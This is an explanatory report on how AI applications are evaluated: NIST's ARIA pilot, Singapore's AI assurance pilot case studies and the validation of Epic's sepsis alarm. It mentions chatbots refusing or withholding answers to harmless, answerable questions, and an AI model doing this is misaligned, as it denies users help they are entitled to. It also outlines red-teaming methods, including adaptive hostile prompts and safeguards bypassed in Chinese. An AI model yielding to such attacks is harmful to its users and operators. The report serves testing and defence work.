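The travel planner did better in the scripted test than with field testers. Annotators gave it the best possible score on three of the five scripted questions, including whether its information was current. With field testers, its score for out-of-date information rose to 2.81. A buyer who saw only the scripted results would have thought the application safer than it was.

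The TV chatbot's field test score was the worst of its three published scores because of the users' ratings, but on the five shared questions it did better with ordinary users than with attackers. The field testers found it unhelpful and incomplete, yet they firmly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. Annotators did find guardrail violations in the same test and scored them at 3.26. The chatbot may have withheld harmless information, which counts as a violation and would also annoy users. Or it may have revealed spoilers that the testers missed, since people who haven't watched a series can't always recognise them. These two problems would need opposite fixes, so the developer would have to read the conversations to find out which occurred.

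The meal planner reversed the usual pattern, scoring 6.30 on the script and 2.80 with field testers. On whether it worked as claimed, annotators gave it 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the model may have performed poorly on isolated automated prompts, or that the script may not have resembled how people plan meals.

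The script's wording gives some support to the last two explanations. Several of its prompts sound like replies in a longer conversation, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant" and another that asks why there is no cheese in the ingredients. If the script sent any of these without the earlier messages, even a good chatbot could have been confused. The first explanation is less persuasive for the shared questions, because annotators scored both tests, but it could still account for the users' favourable ratings. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. Under the maximum rule, those few scripted exchanges set its overall score, and its conversations with people did not affect it.

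Every application had some guardrail violations in every test, and each scored worse on this measure with red teamers than with field testers. That is to be expected, since red teamers were trying to cause violations, and it suggests that the annotators were measuring something real.

Other apparent agreements look doubtful. Annotators' scores for low-value information were 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three chatbots built on different models are unlikely to be so similar in wordiness, so the scores may reflect a shortage of data or the way NIST processed it. The entire pilot produced only 65 annotations in this category, partly because the design called for them only where an annotator had found a violation. Greenberg and colleagues name superfluous content as a recurring risk, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence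 on guardrails.

NIST warns against comparing applications with each other, because each had a different task and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. This second problem also weakens comparisons between tests. A gap as large as 6.30 against 2.80 is worth investigating, but the travel planner's 2.88 against 2.36 could easily be due to chance.

### How close the field test came to real use

The field testers wrote their own messages about programmes, meals and trips they had chosen. This makes the test much closer to real use than a benchmark, in which nobody changes their mind, misunderstands an answer or asks a follow-up question the designer didn't expect.

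The tests with users still fell well short of real operation, because nobody had to eat the meal or catch the train. A parent planning dinner for a child with a nut allergy would probably read every ingredient, while a volunteer might glance at the recipe and rate it as accurate. The questionnaire asked whether testers would cook the dish, but people often don't do what they say they will. In the evaluation plan, Schwartz and colleagues fairly describe the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

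The applications were also artificial, because developers built or adapted them for the three scenarios and knew the guardrails in advance. Applications could not retain information about users between sessions, so the pilot could not show whether people come to rely on a chatbot or stop checking its answers over several weeks. The federal volunteers also probably read English well and use computers at work, unlike some chatbot users.

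Nineteen field testers can easily miss a fairly common fault. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous recipe in one conversation out of 20. If 19 testers each held one conversation with it, the chance that none of them would see the fault is 0.95^19, or about 38%. For a fault in one conversation out of 100, the chance is 83%. The pilot was a trial of the method, and these odds make it unsuitable as a safety check of the applications.

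NIST traded realism for control and openness. It could have users try several rival products on the same task without knowing which was which, which a company running a pilot at work can seldom do. It could also let hundreds of strangers attack the applications without endangering anybody's data. Companies collect feedback on their products in use, but Schwartz and colleagues note in the design document that companies rarely release it for research.

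### Limits that NIST wants to fix

The largest gap in the scoring is its treatment of uncertainty. NIST is considering methods such as bootstrapping, in which analysts repeatedly redraw samples from the existing data and measure how much the score changes. With so few testers, the ranges would probably be wide, but they would help a developer judge which differences to take seriously.

NIST decided which questions counted towards the score only after testing had finished. As a result, the annotators and users had answered different questions, and nobody can tell how much of the gap between them is real disagreement. NIST plans to write the two sets of questions together. It may also give more weight to the more important questions; in the pilot, a guardrail violation counted for no more than unnatural dialogue.

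The design document described an example index covering four kinds of risk, including safety and harmful bias. The published scores cover only the one NIST calls validity and reliability, which is roughly whether the application does what it should and keeps doing it. So although the pilot used spoilers to represent leaks of private data, it did not produce a privacy score.

Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that human studies and red teaming need specialised staff and a large initial investment. NIST hopes to automate part of the annotation once it has validated the manual process.

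### From a central test to tools for organisations

NIST had scheduled a full evaluation for spring 2025 but does not appear to have reported one. It had expected the programme to eventually have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. Its later publications mostly help other organisations design their own tests.

In July 2025, *NIST AI Use Scenarios Library* (Choong and Greene) invited companies, agencies and researchers to describe how they use AI on a structured worksheet. NIST intends to turn the replies into realistic scenarios for particular sectors, which could replace some of the pilot scenarios that only loosely resembled real uses. A hospital, for instance, would learn more from testing a chatbot on a discharge letter than on a TV plot. NIST will publish the library but withhold some scenarios for its own evaluations, so that developers cannot prepare for them.

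In February 2026, a month after NIST's draft guide on benchmarks, NIST researchers published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST, they warn that some common ways of calculating benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty or depend on assumptions that evaluators haven't noticed. Their advice on estimating uncertainty is equally relevant to the ARIA pilot, whose scores had no uncertainty estimates.

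NIST published two more general documents in 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to assemble a set of tests based on their own objectives. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September, describes the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation for anyone who wants to run one.

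ARIA's use of annotators also suggests a partial remedy for the shortage of ground truth after release, which NIST's workshops on monitoring identified. Each month, an organisation could ask trained annotators to read a random sample of live conversations. This would produce an error rate from actual use, although the annotators would sometimes disagree and would not see what users did with the answers.

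An agency that runs the pilot's method itself can test a chatbot with its own staff on its own tasks, so it doesn't need stand-ins for users. But it would also write the scenarios, choose the annotators and decide how to combine the scores, which could bias the results because it may already want to buy the product. Replacing one median with a mean changed the TV chatbot's overall score by 0.74 points, so an agency should settle its scoring rules before it sees any results.

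## Singapore's pilot with companies already using generative AI

In 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised tests of applications that companies already used or meant to release. NIST's pilot, by contrast, tested chatbots that developers had built or adapted for it. The Singapore organisers wanted to learn how outside specialists should test generative AI, which produces text or other content, once a company has built it into a working product.

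The Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had an application to test with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Some organisations chose their own tester, and the foundation matched the others with one. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or used the application, and had to test the whole application, not only the language model inside it. The organisers did not ask to see the results. Participation was voluntary, unlike compliance with the EU's duties on providers of high-risk AI.

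### Real products with artificial inputs

Of the 17 applications, nine were in full use, seven were in a trial release or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Most did office work. Fifteen summarised text, 13 answered questions from a collection of documents and 12 extracted data from free text, so at least six did all three.

Testers used past records or invented inputs, often on a separate copy of the application. According to the foundation, live production data was "not an option during the pilot". The pilot was therefore a trial of testing services, not a limited release of the products.

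Tests of this kind fall between a benchmark and a field test. They include the product's own search software, filters and company instructions, but nobody acts on the outputs. That was a serious gap in the pilot, because 12 of the 17 applications relied on a person to check the AI's work, and the tests could not measure how well people checked it.

Some tests were further from real use than the list of participants suggests. Five of the 17 organisations were software companies that made products for business clients. One, Tookitaki, sells an assistant that helps banks investigate possible money laundering. Its tester had no client data and worked in Tookitaki's own test environment, according to AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025).

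### A hospital's summaries of bowel examinations

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that summarises reports of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and laboratory reports on tissue removed during them. It also recommends follow-up under US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the application widely without having a person verify every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust.

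It had been using an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. Such scores may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count (polyps are growths in the bowel) can make the whole summary useless.

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, designed a more specific test. It used about 100 anonymised past reports, for which medical experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application listed eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, in a fixed format. SoftServe then ran four checks with ordinary computer code:

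1. Does each fact match the experts' version?
2. Does the recommendation match the experts' version?
3. Are the facts consistent with each other? If the application found no growths of a certain type, it should not give a size for the largest one.
4. Does the recommendation follow from the guidelines?

The application sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. Suppose a patient has five polyps, one of them large, and either finding alone justifies an early repeat examination. If the application counts only three polyps, it still gives the correct advice because of the large one. The same miscount in a patient with five small polyps could delay the next examination by years. A test that checked only the recommendation would pass the first case without revealing the counting error that could cause this delay.

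Small error rates also add up. If the application extracted each of the eight facts correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only 78% of reports (0.97^8).

The test was flawed because SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases in the guidelines. The sample was also small for a hospital that hopes to stop checking every summary. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%. SoftServe suggested showing the source sentence for each fact the application extracted and sending doubtful cases to a person.

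### Finding the step that failed

An application that answers questions from documents has at least two steps. It searches for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Either step can cause a wrong answer, and each needs a different fix.

The Swiss software company Unique makes an investment research assistant for bank advisers. Its account of its part in the pilot, *AI Verify Foundation*, reports about 200 test cases. Unique supplied roughly half, using anonymised but realistic financial data, and the testing firm QuantPi added altered versions with typing errors and harder wording.

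QuantPi scored the search separately from the answers. One of its search measures, mean reciprocal rank, scores a question 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, ½ if it is second, ¼ if it is fourth, and so on. Three questions with those results would average (1 + ½ + ¼) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.58.

Software converted each answer and its reference answer into lists of numbers and measured their similarity, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. This is a crude measure of truth, since "the fund holds the stock" and "the fund no longer holds the stock" are very similar sentences. QuantPi therefore also checked whether the retrieved passages supported each claim in an answer. Unique reports that poor search results often caused poor answers, and that it changed its search methods and its instructions to the model in response. Unique published no scores from before and after the changes, so outsiders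 can't tell how much they helped.

Testers can also test the search separately by asking the same questions twice, first with a handful of relevant documents and then with the full database. If the answer is right the first time and wrong the second, the extra documents have probably disrupted the search. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) includes this method in its test design for an unnamed wealth manager. But the wealth manager excluded its own prompts and documents for privacy reasons, so the tester, LatticeFlow AI, supplied the data and mostly assessed the underlying model rather than the whole application, which the pilot aimed to test.

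Lack of access also caused trouble with a road safety chatbot. It was difficult to find the causes of false answers without seeing what the search had retrieved (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

### Making test data for one application

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. No public benchmark contains a particular bank's client emails or an airport's current shop list. Only five pairs used benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as offensive content. LatticeFlow AI often had to correct serious flaws in public benchmarks before using them.

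Past records are the most realistic alternative, but somebody has to remove personal details and add correct answers. Where records are missing, testers can invent cases. For Tookitaki's assistant, the testing firm Resaro created money-laundering alerts and had the application write 400 case summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 from data with deliberate errors, such as misspelt names and negative ages. Because Resaro had created the alerts, it knew the correct facts. It measured precision, the share of a summary's facts that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct facts that the summary included. If an alert contains ten facts and its summary states eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75% and recall is 60%.

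Invented cases can also be unrealistic. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025), about a public health chatbot, found that artificial attacks often did not resemble real users' behaviour. One tester asked a language model to write questions from the company's documents. Questions written this way usually have answers in the documents and may borrow their wording, whereas customers use their own words and ask about things the documents don't cover.

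Tests can also be unrealistic when they don't cover the languages people use. Testing of a manufacturer's internal chatbot showed that safeguards that work in English can fail in Chinese (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). An English-only test would have passed the chatbot even though many of its users could have bypassed its safeguards.

### Checking a language model used as a judge

Standard Chartered, an international bank, has a tool that drafts emails from its wealth managers to their clients. The bank worried about false statements, missing information and wording that breaks its own rules, such as promises about investments. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested the tool. The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two draft emails for each, then worked with PwC to create more,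 including unusual cases.

PwC used a second language model as a judge, because fixed rules like those in the hospital test cannot easily assess whether an email is clear or engaging. PwC turned the bank's instructions for the tool into a checklist, had the judge check each draft against it, and calculated the percentage of requirements met. The judge also compared the drafts with the client data to find contradictions and invented details. Most testers in the pilot used such judges, because people cannot read thousands of outputs.

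A judge can be wrong, so human experts at some point have to mark the same outputs. PwC did this for a subset of the emails but published no agreement figure. The calculation is simple. Suppose an expert and a judge each review 100 drafts:

| | Expert: acceptable | Expert: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Judge: faulty | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

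The judge and the expert agree on 86 + 4 = 90 drafts, or 90%, but a judge that approved every draft without reading it would also agree with the expert 90% of the time.

Kappa, which Bean and colleagues used for their human reviewers, corrects for agreement by chance. If the two marked drafts independently at these rates, they would both accept 82.8% (0.90 × 0.92) and both reject 0.8% (0.10 × 0.08), for a total agreement of 83.6%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most possible, which is (90 − 83.6) ÷ (100 − 83.6) = 0.39 here and 0 for the judge that approves everything.

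The most important figure for the bank is that the judge missed six of the ten faulty drafts. The totals are close, with eight drafts flagged by the judge and ten by the expert, but only four drafts were flagged by both. Ten faulty drafts are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, so a tester should deliberately add more to the sample.

Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Leigh Bates of PwC writes in the foundation's main report that the firm has not observed this in its assessments so far, while LatticeFlow AI lists it as a known bias. Using a judge from a different developer is an easy precaution.

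AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, which covers a later test of a job-matching feature, says model judges avoid human fatigue and subjectivity. They do, but a model judge can be consistent and still miss the same six faults every time.

Even with language models as judges, the bank's test took PwC about 520 hours and the bank about 100, while the models cost a few hundred dollars. Most of the work went into planning, writing the checklist and reviewing the results, so the savings come when the bank repeats the test on later versions.

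### An airport chatbot under attack and in ordinary conversation

AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers travellers' questions about topics such as check-in, shops and transport. The airport's operator wanted to know whether people could make the chatbot produce harmful content, and whether it gave false information or refused to answer reasonable questions. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested copies of the live system.

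PRISM Eval, from Paris, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Its software adjusted each attack in response to the chatbot's replies. A judge model scored the replies from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps an attack needed.

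Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, instead simulated ordinary travellers, running about 100 conversations on each topic. One of its judges split every reply into separate claims and looked for each in the airport's knowledge base. Another looked for refusals to answer questions that the knowledge base could answer. The firm refined its judges over three or four rounds to match criteria agreed with the airport, and reviewers then checked a sample by hand.

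Whether an answer counts as false depends on the definition used. Suppose AskMax tells a traveller that a lounge has showers, but the knowledge base doesn't mention showers. The answer fails if the knowledge base must support every claim, but passes if the answer only has to be consistent with it. Under either definition, a claim that matches an outdated page passes. Someone would have to compare the answers with the airport itself to find those errors.

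The team changed its priorities midway, after it found recurring problems in the first conversations. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it makes the results a less useful estimate of how often travellers encounter them.

### Deciding what score is good enough

According to the airport case study, no accepted threshold exists for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the operator had to interpret the results by its own standards.

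The testers of the public health chatbot scored its replies to inappropriate requests from 1, where it fully complies, to 5, where it refuses and redirects the user to something safe. They warn that an overall score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. If 975 of 1,000 replies score 5 and the other 25 score 1, the average is 4.9, even though the chatbot has given harmful advice 25 times. A company could guard against this by also setting a maximum number of replies that can score 1 or 2.

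Catching a rare failure can also take more tests than people expect. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. In the foundation's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, incorrectly puts the number needed at about 10,000. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred.

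### What the participants published

The case studies explain the methods in useful detail but leave out the scores. Few say what the company changed.

| Application | Pass mark | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | None given | Facts listed in a fixed format, for the test |
| Investment research assistant | Similarity thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, but no required share of answers | Search methods and instructions to the model |
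| Bank emails | None given | None given |
| Airport chatbot | A score of 3 or more counts as a successful attack, but no limit on successes | A phase for improvements, with no details |

Confidentiality probably helped to recruit participants, since a bank is unlikely to volunteer if it expects its chatbot's error rate to be published. Even with confidentiality assured, PwC and Standard Chartered spent considerable time on contracts and risk reviews before they could start.

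But secrecy also limits what can be learned from the pilot. Its case studies are good evidence that outside firms can test such products in a few weeks, but weak evidence that the products are safe or that the tests made them safer. The participants were volunteers, and the testing firms sell the methods praised in the case studies.

### From the pilot to a continuing programme

IMDA used the lessons from the pilot to write voluntary guidelines for companies. The consultation version, issued with the pilot's results, covered four risks: false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. IMDA's later *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five risks. It recommends testing before an application goes live and gives guidance on how much testing to do and what scores are good enough.

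On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched a permanent successor to the pilot, a sandbox that was still listed as ongoing in May 2026 in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an OECD database. By then the programme had tested 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* counts from February 2025, so that total includes the pilot. The sandbox itself had therefore added 13 in its first ten months, which is slow growth for a voluntary scheme with free publicity.

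The new applications include riskier ones, such as a chatbot that gives children emotional support and software agents that do accounting. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that advises junior doctors on treatment and doses. In a test of a legal research tool, Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* found that small changes in a question's framing could change the correct answer. A test question therefore needs enough detail to have only one correct answer.

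In May 2026 Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which was due to start by the third quarter of the year, according to the Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation could help a hospital or bank choose a competent tester, but it would not help them decide what error rate to accept.

Companies elsewhere, mostly in finance, have begun to test in similar ways. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes a regulatory sandbox in which Hong Kong banks develop and test generative AI.

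LatticeFlow AI assessed Unique's investment assistant against guidance from the Swiss financial regulator. According to LatticeFlow AI's *Unique AI Investment Insights Agent* (2026), the testers used an ordinary user account on the production platform, so they tested the same software a bank would get. They concluded that the assistant's design and performance allow a bank to comply with the guidance. However, they left each bank to set its own pass marks and repeat the tests on its own documents, because the assistant's performance depends on the data it searches.

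## A hospital sepsis alarm checked after it was already in use

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using an AI alarm for sepsis when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called its first independent validation. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed, so an alarm that gave doctors a few hours' warning could save many lives.

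Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released the alarm in 2018 as the Epic Sepsis Model. The model is a formula that weighs items in a patient's record, including whether the patient has received antibiotics, and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic built it with data from three health care organisations. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

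### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers compared these scores with sepsis cases identified from official surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and signs of organ damage. According to Kamran and colleagues, they left out stays in which staff could have received an alert, so the test resembled running the software silently, without showing staff its alerts. The study counted the alerts that the hospital's threshold of 6 would have triggered.

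The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

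The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but staff respond to alerts. The published totals are enough to calculate how the alarm would have performed.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 (hits) | 6,128 (false alarms) | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 (misses) | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Four standard measures come from this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
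|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm | 843 ÷ 2,552 | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who did not set it off | 29,775 ÷ 35,903 | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that were correct | 843 ÷ 6,971 | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis | 29,775 ÷ 31,484 | 95% |

The last figure offers little reassurance, because 93% of all the patients had no sepsis. A patient without an alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, against 6.6% for patients in general, so a doctor learned very little when the alarm didn't sound. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way as raw agreement with the bank's email judge. The alarm classified 80% of stays correctly, but an alarm that never sounded would have been right for 93%.

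Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis at any point in the stay. If they rechecked patients whenever the score passed the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Nurses who answer that many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

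The alarm also has to find patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. Only 183 of the 843 hits were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

### Epic's objections

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It considered the threshold of 6 low, suited to a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and said a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also argued that the 183 patients showed the alarm's value, because staff might otherwise have missed them (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

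The objection to the threshold is fair for false alarms, since a threshold above 6 would have produced fewer of them. But it would also have missed more sepsis cases than the two-thirds already missed, and 6 was within Epic's suggested range. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The first version of the model had fixed weights, so a hospital could change when the alarm sounded and who received it, but not how the model ranked patients.

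A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He considered Epic's definition, which relied only on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical meaning (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

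Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Even an inaccurate alarm could help if it made nurses look at patients more often. However, hospitals often retrain staff when they install an alarm, and only a comparison such as a randomised trial can separate the two effects. Kamran and colleagues also cite less favourable work by Burgin and colleagues, which found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

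### Predictions that follow the doctor

A model can appear to predict sepsis by detecting that a doctor already suspects it. Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:15 p.m. the model reads the new orders and its score jumps. At 4 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that accepts any alert before 4 p.m. will credit the model with almost two hours' warning, although the doctor noticed first. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

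To measure the effect, Kamran and colleagues scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, each time with an earlier cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

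| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model could therefore look excellent or useless on the same patients, depending on when evaluators stopped counting its predictions. Before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, it ranked patients no better than chance.

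Besides leakage, the AUC of Epic's model may have fallen because records contain less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the earliest cut-off and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. By this rough comparison, more than half of the decline came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest from Epic's reliance on what doctors had done.

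Different cut-offs may also help explain why published results for the first version vary so widely. Its AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, so the study cannot have prompted the project, though it may have influenced it. Epic made three main changes:

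- It replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
- It let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.
- It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far, covering 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. It used scores calculated live after each health system had switched to the new version. The old version kept running silently on the same patients, and the new one performed better at all four. To make the health systems comparable, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the alarm would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

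| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each system. The model still uses medication records, so some leakage is possible, but it can't account for much of the improvement.

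Even so, at least 74% of alerts were false at every system. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were less often correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer there. Of every 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 180 had sepsis, and the alarm caught 60% of them, or 108. It wrongly flagged only 4% of the other 9,820, but that is 393 people, so nearly four in five alerts were false. The AUC is based on comparing patients with sepsis to patients without it, one pair at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is.

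False alarms are a problem for every sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that developers of rival models such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch generally report higher AUCs than Epic's, while the simpler scoring rules that many hospitals use do worse. These comparisons are rough because the studies covered different patients. Whether a false alarm matters depends on the response. A nurse can check a patient's temperature and blood pressure in a few minutes, but unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria.

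By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Testing the alarm in each hospital

The thresholds in the table are the best argument for local validation, or testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the cases at Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The differences remained even though all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own records.

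The researchers think the model finds sepsis more easily in people who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals were all large referral hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. An earlier study of the model's first version, covering more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals, also linked the model's performance to local conditions such as how common sepsis was (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

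Local testing can also reveal gaps that are not visible in a vendor's average. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore the new model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches only 42% of all cases. A hospital could reduce the gap without changing the model by running blood counts faster.

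A hospital that has no alarm yet can run one silently for a few months while doctors review a sample of patients' charts to determine who had sepsis. It can then count how many alerts each threshold would produce per shift and decide how many its nurses can handle. It can also test a rule that blocks repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours. In the 2026 study, such a rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false.

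An alarm is harder to test silently once staff depend on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues say the ideal design would have run both versions silently, but the four systems needed a working alarm for patient care. Running only the old version silently was a reasonable compromise, though it slightly favoured the old version. That version uses antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after the new alarm had prompted a doctor to prescribe them.

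Many hospitals skip local validation, and smaller ones may have no staff who can do it. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, urged health systems to support data scientists for this work, as they already support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. Hospitals in a region could share a team of data scientists, though each hospital would still need results for its own patients.

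### How a working alarm changes its own score

Once staff respond to an alarm, their response affects the outcomes used to judge it. The distortion can go either way.

Suppose 100 patients set off the alarm and 20 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Doctors treat all 100 promptly and stop the infection in ten of the 20 before it damages any organs. The records then contain only ten sepsis cases among the 100 alerts, so the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 20% to 10%. More effective treatment would make the alarm appear even less accurate.

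The opposite can happen because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when doctors order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose ten other flagged patients have organ damage from another cause, such as dehydration. If the alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them as a precaution, all ten may be recorded as sepsis cases, and the alarm would seem to have been right about them.

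Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced, and found no significant change. This makes large distortions less likely, but it is weaker evidence against smaller ones because prevented cases and wrongly labelled cases would partly cancel out. The four systems had also used the old alarm for years, so their earlier rates were not free of its influence.

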